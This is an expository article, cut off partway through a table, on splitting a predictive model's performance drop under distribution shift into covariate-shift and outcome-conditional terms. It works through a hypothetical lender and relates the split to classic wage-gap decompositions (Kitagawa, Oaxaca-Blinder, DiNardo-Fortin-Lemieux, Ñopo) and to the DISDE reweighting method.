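# Decomposing real distribution shifts into covariate shift and outcome-conditional shift

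## The two kinds of shift and how a performance drop is split between them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it is later used on. It can occur when a hospital buys a model fitted to other hospitals' patients, or when a tax office applies last year's model to this year's returns. Models often perform worse after such a shift. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to tell how much of the drop comes from a different mix of cases and how much from a different relation between a case's features and its outcome.

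The source is the population that supplied the training data, and the target is the population to which someone applies the model. Each case has recorded features, the covariates X, which the model receives as input, and an outcome Y, which it predicts. X might be a patient's age and diagnoses, and Y whether the patient returns to hospital within thirty days. In either population the joint distribution of the two factors into a pair of pieces:

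P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(Y | X) gives the probability of each outcome for a given kind of case. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) between source and target. Outcome-conditional shift is a change in P(Y | X), also called Y|X-shift, outcome shift, concept shift or concept drift.

Both kinds of shift have ordinary causes, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists some of them. P(X) changes when two datasets come from different times or places, or when the training data under-represent some group. P(Y | X) changes when measurement errors change, when people start to behave differently, or when an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome is more common in one population than in the other.

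*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, defines the terms more strictly, so that covariate shift means P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept drift means P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The joint distribution can also be factored as P(Y) P(X | Y), and a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed is called label shift. Decomposition methods need the looser definitions, because in real data P(X) and P(Y | X) usually change together and the methods have to split the performance drop between them.

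### Adding and subtracting one quantity

A loss function scores a single prediction. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Conditional risk is the model's average loss on cases with a given value x of the covariates, in one population. Write R₀(x) for the conditional risk in the source and R₁(x) for that in the target, and write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the source's X and the target's X. The model itself is the same throughout. The performance drop is then the rise in average loss:

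E₁[R₁(X)] − E₀[R₀(X)]

Two things differ between the first expression and the second, the conditional risk and the population over which one averages it. To separate them, take a quantity that belongs to neither population: E₁[R₀(X)], the source conditional risk averaged over the target's X. This is the loss the model would have if the target's mix of cases arrived but each kind of case still behaved as it did in the source. Subtract it, add it back, and the drop becomes

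(E₁[R₀(X)] − E₀[R₀(X)]) + E₁[R₁(X) − R₀(X)]

The first part, the covariate term, holds the conditional risk at its source values and changes only the mix of inputs. The second part, the outcome term, holds the mix at the target's and changes only the conditional risk. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents the same split as a path through three distributions, from P₀(X)P₀(Y | X) to P₁(X)P₀(Y | X) to P₁(X)P₁(Y | X). The two terms sum exactly to the performance drop for any model and loss function. Changing P(Y | X) first and P(X) second is equally valid but usually gives different terms.

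### A worked example

A hypothetical lender predicts repayment from one covariate, whether a borrower is salaried (group A) or self-employed (group B). Most people in both groups repay, so the most accurate model with only this covariate predicts repayment for everybody, and its error rate in each group equals that group's default rate. The lender fits the model in one region and opens in another, where a larger share of borrowers are self-employed and both groups default more often.

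| | Share of A | Share of B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Target's mix with the source's error rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Per thousand borrowers, there are 140 errors in the source (80 in A and 60 in B), 200 in the middle row (50 and 150), and 300 in the target (75 and 225). The covariate term is therefore 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, and the outcome term is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Together they make up the whole rise of 0.16, and outcome-conditional shift accounts for five eighths of it.

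A group's contribution to the covariate term is the change in its population share times its source error rate. A's share falls by 0.3 and its source error rate is 0.10, so it contributes −0.03. B's share rises by 0.3 and its source error rate is 0.30, so it contributes +0.09. A group's contribution to the outcome term is the change in its error rate times its target share, which is 0.025 for A and 0.075 for B.

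Nobody can draw a sample from the distribution in the middle row, but the lender can compute its error rate by reweighting old records. Each source borrower gets the weight P₁(x)/P₀(x), which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in B, and the weighted error rate is 0.20. Reweighting requires known outcomes (labels) only from the source, plus covariates from the target. The outcome term also requires labels from the target, so a lender who is still waiting to see whether the new borrowers repay can calculate the covariate term, 0.06, but not the outcome term, 0.10.

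The calculation breaks down if the target contains a group that the source lacks. Suppose the new region also had pensioners and the old one had none. The source would then have no default rate for pensioners, and computing their weight would mean dividing by zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states more generally that the usual Y|X-shift is ill-defined where the two populations do not cover the same values of X. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing conditional risks only on an artificial shared distribution that puts most of its weight on values of X common to both populations.

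### Loss for one model, as against distance between populations

Both terms are amounts of loss for one particular model, not measures of how far apart the populations are. Suppose a second model predicts default for all of the lender's borrowers. Its error rates are 0.90 and 0.70 in the source and 0.85 and 0.55 in the target, so its overall error falls from 0.86 to 0.70, with a covariate term of −0.06 and an outcome term of −0.10. The borrowers changed in exactly the same way as before, but both terms are now negative instead of positive because the model is different.

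The covariate term can also be zero after a large shift in P(X). The changes in the groups' shares always sum to zero, so the term vanishes if the conditional risk is the same for every x. If both groups had defaulted at 14% in the source, the lender could have gone from mostly salaried borrowers to no salaried borrowers, and the covariate term would still have been zero. The two terms can also cancel, so a steady overall error rate is weak evidence that nothing has shifted. With target default rates of 0.08 and 0.20 instead of 0.15 and 0.45, the overall error would have stayed at 0.14, because the outcome term of −0.06 would have offset the covariate term of +0.06.

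Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) stress in *Why did the Model Fail?* that many distribution shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons why a shift has no effect, which are that the model may make little use of the variable that shifted or the performance metric may be insensitive to the change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that, for deciding when to raise an alarm, distinguishing harmful from benign shifts matters more than distinguishing covariate from label shifts.

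Real data contain many such benign shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured the accuracy of models for tabular data on 14 datasets before and after a shift. On seven of them accuracy did not fall by as much as 4.8 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. On two of those seven it rose, by 9.4 points on the Adult census data and by 2.3 points on a diabetes readmission dataset. A test that compares only the inputs raised an alarm every time on both, so the inputs had clearly shifted. According to the paper, a shift in the inputs changes accuracy only to the extent that it moves probability onto or off the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas a test on the inputs is sensitive to movement anywhere. These figures are total changes in accuracy, so they cannot show whether the two gains came from a negative covariate term or a negative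 outcome term.

### Which repair suits which shift

Feng and colleagues examined two models that lost almost the same amount of accuracy. A model that predicts hospital readmission fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. A model that predicts whether a person has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of outcome-conditional shift. The standard advice is to retrain on a reweighted version of the old data if the covariate term is large and the outcome term is small, and otherwise to collect data from the target and recalibrate or refit.

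Cai and colleagues tried the first half of that advice on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. When the training sample over-represented people aged 25 or under, reweighting it to match the general population raised accuracy on that population from 69% to 80%. When the training sample contained nobody over 25, they instead fitted a new model on additional samples of all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. Both cases are covariate shift, but reweighting could not help in the second because the training sample had no older people to give more weight to.

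Even with full overlap, reweighting may not help when the covariate term is large. It helps a model that had to compromise between kinds of case and favoured those common in the source. The lender's model made no such compromise, because with the weights 0.625 and 2.5 the best prediction in each group is still repayment, so the covariate term stays at 0.06. The term arises because self-employed borrowers are harder to predict from what the lender records, and the new region has more of them.

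New labels can reduce the error caused by an outcome-conditional shift. If the default rate in group B had risen to 0.60, a model refitted on target data would switch its prediction for that group and cut the group's error rate from 0.60 to 0.40. But both default rates in the table are below one half, so the refitted model would still predict repayment for everyone and be wrong 30% of the time, however many labels the lender bought.

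A new feature might do better. Suppose that 20% of self-employed borrowers in the source and 50% in the target have been in business for less than a year, and that in both regions these new businesses default 70% of the time and established ones 20%. The default rate in B is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30 in the source and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 in the target, as in the table, although neither kind of business defaults at a different rate in the target. The age of the business is an omitted variable, meaning that it affects Y but is not a recorded covariate, and a change in its distribution within B appears as a change in P(Y | X). A lender who starts to record it, and can also look it up in the source records, can predict default for the new businesses and lower the target error from 0.30 to 0.20 without new labels from the target.

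Mistaking one kind of shift for the other can also make performance estimates less accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test of importance weighting, which estimates a model's performance on new data by reweighting labelled reference data. The model in the test predicts which users will leave a service. The estimate was accurate for a simulated shift with more low-activity users. Its error was substantially larger when a faulty database join set the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. This is presumably because a recorded zero no longer necessarily means that a user is inactive after the faulty join, so P(Y | X) for the recorded features has changed, while reweighting assumes that it stays the same.

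Other methods make related assumptions. Causal approaches, for instance, assume invariance, meaning that the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every domain. There are reasons to doubt this in tabular data, which consists of recorded attributes such as those in census or hospital records. People mostly label the same picture the same way anywhere, but tables leave out much that affects the outcome, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) warns that under a Y|X-shift the source data may carry little information about the target. Whether the relation between features and outcome is stable enough in real data for methods that assume stability is an empirical question. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observed that few researchers had tried to answer it, even as the number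 of methods grew.

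## Wage gaps between groups and between years: the first decompositions

Demographers and labour economists worked out how to split a difference between two populations long before anyone needed to explain a drop in a machine-learning model's performance. They asked why one country had a higher death rate than another, why men earned more than women, and why wages became more unequal. The arithmetic and most of the difficulties are the same as in the lender's example.

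### Kitagawa's split of a difference between two rates

A crude rate, such as deaths per thousand people, depends on who is in the population and on the risk each kind of person faces. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if it has a lower death rate at every age. Demographers dealt with this by standardisation, applying each country's age-specific rates to one common age structure. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa turned standardisation into a decomposition that accounts for the whole difference between two rates.

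Write p for a group's share of its population and r for the rate within the group, with 0 and 1 for the two populations. Then, summing over groups,

Σp₁r₁ − Σp₀r₀ = Σ(p₁ − p₀)(r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ(r₁ − r₀)(p₀ + p₁)/2

The sum containing p₁ − p₀ is the composition component, in which the shares change and each group's rate stays at its average over the two populations. The sum containing r₁ − r₀ is the rate component, in which the rates change and the shares stay at their averages.

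For the lender's salaried and self-employed borrowers, Kitagawa's composition component is −0.3 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.075, and her rate component is 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.085. The split in the previous section changed the mix first and gave a covariate term of 0.06 and an outcome term of 0.10. Changing the error rates first gives 0.09 and 0.07. Each of Kitagawa's components is the average of the corresponding terms from the two orders.

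The two orders give results that differ by 0.03 because self-employed borrowers became both more common and riskier. Some of the new errors would not have occurred if only one of those things had happened, so neither change alone accounts for them. An analyst can report these errors separately as an interaction, giving 0.06 for the mix, 0.07 for the rates and 0.03 for the interaction. Kitagawa's averages assign half of the interaction to the mix and half to the rates. This is a sensible convention because it treats the two populations alike, but other splits are equally consistent with the data. Some machine-learning methods average over orders in the same way for more than two factors.

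### Oaxaca and Blinder: a regression in place of a table

Kitagawa's formula requires a rate for every subgroup. Wages depend on schooling, age, region and much else, and a table with a cell for every combination soon has more cells than workers. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently replaced the table with two regressions, one for each group of workers being compared.

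Suppose each group's wages, usually in logarithms, follow a linear schedule. A man with characteristics X earns Xβₘ on average and a woman with the same characteristics earns Xβ_f, where X includes a constant for the intercept and each β is a list of coefficients, the price that employers put on each characteristic. Least-squares regression with an intercept has a convenient property: its errors average zero within the sample, so the fitted line passes exactly through the means. Men's mean wage is therefore X̄ₘβₘ and women's is X̄_fβ_f, where the bars denote averages. The gap is

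X̄ₘβₘ − X̄_fβ_f

Now add and subtract X̄_fβₘ, which is the average wage women would earn if employers paid them on the men's schedule:

(X̄ₘ − X̄_f)βₘ + X̄_f(βₘ − β_f)

The explained part of the gap is the difference in characteristics weighted by men's coefficients, and the unexplained part is the difference in coefficients weighted by women's characteristics. In his lecture notes *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, Oaxaca (2009) uses the wages of men and women only as an illustration and states that the techniques apply more widely.

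The unexplained part was called discrimination because of an argument from economic theory. In a market without discrimination, employers who minimise costs pay men and women in proportion to their productivity. Oaxaca sets out the argument in a later chapter. If discrimination raises men's relative pay above their relative productivity by a proportion D, then log(wage ratio) = log(D + 1) + log(productivity ratio). The regression decomposition uses the explained part as the log productivity ratio and the unexplained part as log(D + 1).

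In *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, Oaxaca (1973) first applied the decomposition to data from the 1967 Survey of Economic Opportunity, a large US household survey. Among both white and Black workers, more than half of the wage gap between men and women remained unexplained in his equations with the most variables, and the unexplained share was larger when he left out variables such as occupation and industry.

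Blinder used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, another American household survey, to compare white men with Black men and with white women. He estimated structural equations, which include a worker's schooling and occupation, and reduced-form equations, which include only things settled earlier, such as family background, because schooling and occupation may themselves reflect earlier discrimination. From both, he attributed 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to discrimination of various sorts. The second figure is less surprising given that brothers and sisters have the same parents, so background characteristics can explain hardly any of the gap between white men and white women, and nearly all of it ends up in the unexplained part.

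### Whose coefficients to use

The derivation works equally well if we instead add and subtract X̄ₘβ_f, the average wage men would earn on the women's schedule. In a hypothetical labour market, experience is the only recorded characteristic.

| | Starting wage | Extra pay per year of experience | Mean experience (years) | Mean wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 10.00 | 1.00 | 8 | 18.00 |
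| Women | 10.00 | 0.50 | 5 | 12.50 |

The gap is 5.50 an hour. At men's coefficients, the three extra years of experience account for 3 × 1.00 = 3.00, and the remaining 5 × 0.50 = 2.50 is unexplained. At women's coefficients, the same three years account for 3 × 0.50 = 1.50, and 8 × 0.50 = 4.00 is unexplained. The workers and regressions are the same, but the unexplained share is 45% at men's coefficients and 73% at women's.

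The right choice depends on what employers would pay without discrimination. Men's coefficients are appropriate if employers underpay women and would otherwise pay everyone on the men's schedule. If employers instead overpay men, women's coefficients are appropriate. If the truth is somewhere in between, so is the right schedule, and economists have proposed various averages and pooled regressions to represent it. A schedule halfway between the two gives 2.25 explained and 3.25 unexplained, which is the average of the two answers, as with Kitagawa. But the data contain only the wages that employers actually paid, so we can't tell from any regression on them which schedule would apply without discrimination.

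Dividing the unexplained part among characteristics involves another arbitrary choice, where to set the zero of a scale such as experience. In the table, men and women start at the same wage, so at men's coefficients the whole 2.50 seems to come from the lower reward for women's experience. If we count experience from the fifth year instead of from zero, men's starting wage becomes 15.00 and women's 12.50, the mean of women's rescaled experience is zero, and the whole 2.50 moves to the starting wage, even though the workers are the same. The total doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the zero, but a statement such as "most of the unexplained gap comes from experience" may.

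### Reweighting the workers of one year to look like those of another

The Oaxaca and Blinder method explains a difference in means, which cannot describe a change in wage inequality because inequality depends on the shape of the whole distribution. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) studied the rise in American wage inequality from 1979 to 1988 using hourly wages from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They asked what the distribution of wages in 1988 would have looked like if the workforce had kept its 1979 characteristics.

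Their first example uses a single characteristic, union membership. Among men with twelve years of schooling and ten to thirty years of experience, 47% were union members in 1979 and 35% in 1988. To estimate the 1988 wage distribution with 1979 unionisation, they keep every 1988 worker's wage but give each union member a weight of 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 and each non-member a weight of 0.53/0.65 = 0.82. They then draw the distribution by placing a narrow bell curve at each worker's log wage, scaling it by the worker's weight, and summing the curves. The difference between the reweighted distribution and the unweighted one for 1988 is the effect of the fall in union membership.

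With many characteristics z, the weight is

ψ(z) = P(z | 1979) / P(z | 1988)

This is hard to estimate directly, since few workers share exactly the same schooling, experience, race, industry and so on. Bayes' rule turns it into something easier:

ψ(z) = [P(1979 | z) / P(1988 | z)] × [P(1988) / P(1979)]

P(1979 | z) is the probability that a worker with characteristics z, drawn from the pooled data of both years, comes from 1979. DiNardo and colleagues estimated it with a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In the union example, if the pooled data has equal numbers of workers from each year, a union member has a 57% chance of coming from 1979. The weight is then 0.57/0.43, which matches the earlier 1.34 up to rounding. A domain classifier's probabilities give weights for model loss in the same way.

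They then added four factors one at a time, each time comparing the new distribution with the previous one:

1. They returned the minimum wage, which had lost 27% of its real value, to its 1979 level. Reweighting cannot do this, because the minimum wage affects pay for given characteristics. Instead they replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part of the 1979 distribution, rescaled to fit.
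2. They returned union membership to its 1979 level, given workers' other characteristics.
3. They returned the other characteristics to their 1979 distribution as well.
4. They shifted the wages of 32 groups of workers, defined by sex, schooling and experience, to undo the estimated effect of changes in supply and demand.

The remaining difference from 1979 was unexplained. Each step starts where the previous one stopped, so the contributions add up exactly to the total change.

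Changes in unionization and the other worker characteristics are covariate shift. Changes in the minimum wage, changes in supply and demand, and the unexplained remainder are outcome-conditional shift, because they change what a worker with given characteristics earns. Measured by the standard deviation of log wages, the two covariate steps account for 29% of the rise in inequality among men and the same share among women, and the other steps account for 71%. DiNardo and colleagues also attributed about two thirds of the outcome-conditional part to specific causes. They could do so because they knew the minimum wage in both years and had measures of supply and demand, whereas an analyst with only X and Y from two hospitals has no comparable data.

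### What explained the rise in inequality

The table gives the percentage of each change that DiNardo and colleagues assigned to each factor. The 10–50 differential is the distance between the 10th percentile of log wages and the median, and the 50–90 differential is the distance between the median and the 90th percentile.

| Measure of inequality | Minimum wage | Unions | Other characteristics | Supply and demand | Unexplained |
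| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, standard deviation | 24.8 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Men, 10–50 | 65.7 | −25.6 | 49.7 | 10.9 | −0.7 |
| Men, 50–90 | −0.4 | 33.7 | 2.3 | 27.0 | 37.5 |
| Women, standard deviation | 30.2 | 3.2 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Women, 10–50 | 61.7 | −4.1 | 32.1 | −4.5 | 14.8 |
| Women, 50–90 | −2.5 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 55.6 | 23.0 |

The minimum wage accounts for about two thirds of the widening of the wage gap between the bottom and the middle, and for none of the widening between the middle and the top. The decline of unions left fewer men earning wages near the middle of the distribution. It therefore widened the gap between the middle and the top and narrowed the gap between the bottom and the middle, presumably because the median itself fell. It had little effect on women, whose union membership did not fall much. The share of the rise in men's inequality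 explained by unions is 14%, 34% or −26%, depending on the measure.

The order of the steps also matters. When DiNardo and colleagues began with supply and demand and ended with the minimum wage, the share of the rise in men's standard deviation attributed to unions went from 14.3% to 21%. The combined share of unions and the minimum wage stayed at about 38%, which implies that the minimum wage's share fell from about 25% to about 17%. They explain that supply and demand had pushed many low-skilled workers down to the level where a minimum wage makes a difference, so undoing that effect first leaves fewer workers for the minimum wage to help.

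DiNardo and colleagues concluded that labour market institutions were as important as supply and demand. This is a fair summary of their figures, with two reservations. First, the unexplained part includes skill-biased technological change, meaning new technology that raises demand for skilled workers, which many economists would count as demand. Adding the whole unexplained part to the 22% for supply and demand would bring the men's total to 47%, against 39% for institutions. Second, the minimum wage result depends heavily on the cutoff. The legal minimum in 1979 was $2.90, but they set the cutoff at $3.00 because an unusual number of workers earned exactly that, which suggests small spillovers or rounded answers. With the cutoff at $2.90, the minimum wage accounts for 9.7% of the rise in men's standard deviation instead of 24.8%, and for 15.1% instead of 30.2% among women. Their other assumptions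 tend to be cautious. When they allowed a higher minimum wage to destroy some jobs, its estimated effect on inequality grew slightly.

Their strongest evidence probably comes from 1973 to 1979, when the real minimum wage rose and union membership rose slightly. If these institutions compress wages, inequality should have fallen, and it did. The minimum wage accounts for 35% of the fall in men's standard deviation and unions for 26%. If the large effects the method found for the 1980s came only from coinciding trends, there would be no particular reason to expect it to get the direction right in the 1970s.

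### Workers with no counterpart

Reweighting fails where one group has no members, as with the lender's pensioners. The same problem is easy to miss in a regression, because a straight line gives a predicted wage for any characteristics, including combinations that no man or no woman in the data has. The explained and unexplained parts then depend partly on extrapolation.

Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, avoids wage equations altogether. The method matches each woman with the men who have exactly the same recorded characteristics and compares her wage with their average. Workers without a match go into components of their own. Let Mᵢₙ and Mₒᵤₜ be the mean wages of matched and unmatched men, Fᵢₙ and Fₒᵤₜ the same for women, and M* the mean wage of matched men after weighting them to have the characteristics of matched women. If a share s of men and a share q of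 women have no match, the gap between mean wages is

s(Mₒᵤₜ − Mᵢₙ) + (Mᵢₙ − M*) + (M* − Fᵢₙ) + q(Fᵢₙ − Fₒᵤₜ)

The two bracketed differences in the middle are the explained and unexplained parts of the Oaxaca-Blinder method, restricted to comparable workers. The terms in s and q are the contributions of unmatched men and unmatched women. Multiplying out the expression cancels M* and leaves men's overall mean wage minus women's.

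Ñopo (2004), in *The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000*, applied the method to surveys of workers in Lima, matching on age, schooling, marital status and whether the person was born in the city. In the sample, 30% of the working women had no matching man, and 23% of the working men had no matching woman. The unmatched men earned considerably more than the matched men. Men earned on average 45% more per hour than women. Ñopo assigns 11 of these points to unmatched workers and 6 to differences in how the characteristics are distributed among matched men and women, which leaves 28 points unexplained.

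Those 11 points make it hard to dismiss unmatched workers as a technical nuisance. When Ñopo describes workers in more detail, he finds highly educated men with over ten years in managerial jobs who have no female counterpart. The decomposition counts their high wages as a difference in characteristics, but the absence of women from such jobs is part of what a study of the gender gap is meant to explain.

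The choice of mix also affects the unexplained part, which averages gaps that vary from one kind of worker to another. In Lima the raw gap was 20% among workers in their twenties and 128% among those aged 60 or more, though this comparison mixes the effect of age with differences between generations. Similarly, a model's conditional risk may have risen sharply for some cases and hardly at all for others, so the outcome term depends on which cases the analyst averages over.

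### The assumptions behind the split

*Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) surveys the field and sets out the conditions under which the parts of a gap can be interpreted as their names suggest. It calls these parts the composition effect and the wage structure effect, which are less loaded terms than "explained" and "unexplained".

One assumption is overlap, meaning that no characteristics occur in only one group. Ñopo's method in effect compares the groups only where this holds and reports the rest of the gap separately.

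These decompositions also assume that the alternative wage schedule is one of those actually observed, and that it would stay the same if the mix of workers changed. This rules out general equilibrium effects. If union membership in 1988 had stood at its 1979 level, non-union employers might have paid differently to compete for workers or to keep unions out. DiNardo and colleagues admit that it is "a misuse of language" to call their reweighted curve the distribution that would have prevailed. It shows only 1979 characteristics paid at 1988 rates.

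The most disputed assumption is ignorability, which requires that, among workers with the same recorded characteristics, unrecorded characteristics have the same distribution in both groups. It allows unrecorded characteristics to be correlated with recorded ones. Suppose that abler people stay in school longer, and that their ability adds 0.30 to their hourly wage for each extra year of schooling. A regression that includes schooling but not ability will overstate the wage gain from each year of schooling by 0.30. If the error is the same for men and women, it cancels from the difference in coefficients, and the unexplained part is still correct. The explained part then measures the combined effect of schooling and the ability that goes with it.

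Fortin and colleagues and several other economists have pointed out that, when ignorability and overlap hold, the unexplained part also estimates an average treatment effect, with group membership as the treatment. As in any study without random assignment, the quality of the estimate depends on which characteristics were recorded.

### Why the unexplained part is not a measure of discrimination

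In the hypothetical market, men gain 1.00 an hour for each year of experience and women gain 0.50. Surveys often don't record how many years a person has actually worked. DiNardo and colleagues, for example, use potential experience, which is age minus years of schooling minus five. Suppose the experience in the hypothetical data is also potential experience, and that the men worked in all of those years and the women in half of them. Suppose also that every employer pays everyone 10.00 plus 1.00 per year actually worked. Women with five potential years then have 2.5 actual years on average and earn 12.50. Their wages rise by 0.50 for each potential year, as in the table. The decomposition gives an unexplained gap of 2.50 or 4.00, even though men and women with the same working history earn the same.

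So the unexplained part can be positive where employers pay equally for equal experience. It can also understate discrimination. If women have more of some unrecorded quality that employers value, the unexplained part is too small, and better data would increase it. It is also too small if the recorded characteristics themselves result from unequal treatment. If an employer refuses to promote women, men and women end up in different occupations, and a regression that includes occupation counts the resulting difference in pay as explained. When Ñopo added occupation, firm size and the formal or informal status of the job to the matching in Peru, in various combinations, the unexplained gap went from about 28% to about 25%. Whether the smaller figure is more accurate depends on how women came to hold their jobs, which a decomposition does not examine.

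The hypothetical market has the same ambiguity. The women may have worked fewer years because they chose to or because employers would not hire them. In either case, the decomposition with actual experience would give an unexplained gap of zero.

Oaxaca himself is cautious about inferring discrimination from a wage gap. In *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, he objects to defining discrimination as the gap that remains after accounting for every known systematic determinant of productivity, because people may not agree on which qualifications are relevant. He adds that some unequal treatment of men and women is legal and socially accepted, so even a perfect measure of unequal treatment would leave open whether to call it discrimination.

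A wage survey also covers only people who earn wages. Working men in Lima were on average three years older than working women, although women are slightly older in the Peruvian population. The women in the data are therefore not a representative sample of all women, and those who left work or never entered it might have earned quite different wages. A lender has the same problem when it sees repayments only from people whose loans it approved.

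The unexplained part is still useful, because an economist who finds that the gap persists after accounting for schooling, experience and region has ruled out some explanations and can look for others. But its size depends on which characteristics the survey recorded. For example, the main American wage files did not record union membership from 1979 to 1982. DiNardo and colleagues recovered it for 1979 by matching workers to a pension survey, which left them with about 35,000 people. Without this match, the effect of declining union membership, apart from whatever the other characteristics picked up, would have appeared as a change in how employers pay workers with given characteristics, rather than as a change in the mix of workers.

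### The same decomposition applied to loss

The Oaxaca and Blinder method gives the terms of the previous section when it is applied to the lender's errors instead of wages. Let the covariate be 1 for self-employed borrowers and 0 for salaried ones, and regress the error on it in each region. The source regression has an intercept of 0.10 and a coefficient of 0.20, and the target regression has 0.15 and 0.30. The mean of the covariate is 0.2 in the source and 0.5 in the target. At the source's coefficients, the difference in characteristics contributes 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, which is the covariate term, and the difference in coefficients contributes 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, which is the outcome term. At the target's coefficients, the covariate term is 0.09 and the outcome term is 0.07, the same figures the lender gets by changing the error rates first.

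| In a wage decomposition | For the loss of a model |
| --- | --- |
| The two groups of workers, or the two years | Source and target |
| A worker's wage | The model's loss on one case |
| The wage schedule | The conditional risk |
| Explained part, or composition effect | Covariate term |
| Unexplained part, or wage structure effect | Outcome term |
| Choice of reference coefficients | Whether the source's or the target's conditional risk stays fixed while the mix changes |
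| Workers with a counterpart in the other group | Cases in the overlap, where a shared distribution puts its weight |
| An unrecorded characteristic | An omitted variable |

An economist fits two wage schedules, one for each group. These correspond to the lender's two conditional risks, one for each region, and not to the lender's single model. The regressions above describe the model's errors and do not change the model.

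The outcome term refers only to the recorded covariates, so an analyst with enough overlap and data can estimate it correctly without ignorability. Ignorability becomes necessary when the analyst claims that borrowers who are truly alike now behave differently. In the previous section, a larger share of new businesses among the self-employed produced 0.075 of the lender's outcome term of 0.10. That figure was correct, but it would have been false to explain it by saying that self-employed people had become worse at repaying, just as it is false that employers in the hypothetical labour market pay women less for the same experience.

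Economists can often model log wages with a straight line, because log wages tend to rise fairly steadily with schooling and, at first, with experience. A model's loss is rarely so close to linear. For example, a model that classifies borrowers by income may make most of its mistakes near the income where its prediction switches from default to repayment, so its error rate rises and then falls as income increases. The reweighting method of DiNardo and colleagues does not need a formula for the outcome, whether that is the wage or the loss. The analyst models only how the two populations differ in X, then takes a weighted average of the observed losses.

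## Employment prediction from West Virginia to Maryland: splitting the drop by reweighting

Economists reweight one year's workers to resemble another's and then average their observed wages. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), does the same with a predictive model's losses and adds a safeguard for cases that occur in only one of the two populations. Their running example is a model that uses census records to predict whether a person has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, where 70% of its predictions are correct, and applied it in Maryland, where 61% are. They assume an analyst who has enough labelled records from Maryland to measure this drop but too few to train a new model, and who wants to know what caused the drop before paying for more data.

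### Why the comparison needs overlap

As in the example of the lender's pensioners, the conditional risk in the source is undefined for kinds of people who don't appear there. The outcome term is therefore defined only on the overlap, the values of x that occur in both states.

Within the overlap, estimating the conditional risk separately for every combination of covariates takes far more labelled data than the analyst has. Even a perfect estimate would be a function of a dozen variables, too many to take in at a glance. The analyst therefore needs a single average over the overlap, and has to decide how much weight each value of x gets.

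Write p(x) and q(x) for the density of X in the source and in the target. For the lender's two groups of borrowers these are simply the groups' shares. Cai and colleagues average over a shared distribution S with density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that it adds up to one. The density is zero wherever p or q is zero. Where one of the two is much larger than the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller, so a kind of person counts for a lot only if both states have plenty of them. If the source and the target have the same mix, S has that mix too.

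### The three terms

Let E_S stand for an average over the shared distribution. The performance drop then splits into three terms:

E₁[R₁(X)] − E₀[R₀(X)] = (E_S[R₀(X)] − E₀[R₀(X)]) + E_S[R₁(X) − R₀(X)] + (E₁[R₁(X)] − E_S[R₁(X)])

The source-to-shared term measures the effect of changing the source's mix of cases to the shared mix, with conditional risk held at the source's. The outcome term measures the effect of changing conditional risk from the source's to the target's on the shared mix. The shared-to-target term then changes the shared mix to the target's, with conditional risk held at the target's. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three terms sum exactly to the drop. Each step uses a population's conditional risk only for kinds of cases that occur in that population. Adding the source-to-shared and shared-to-target terms gives a single figure for covariate shift.

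For the lender, pq/(p + q) is 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 for salaried borrowers (A) and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143 for self-employed ones (B). These become 0.683 and 0.317 when rescaled to add up to one.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.140 |
| Shared mix with the source's error rates | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.163 |
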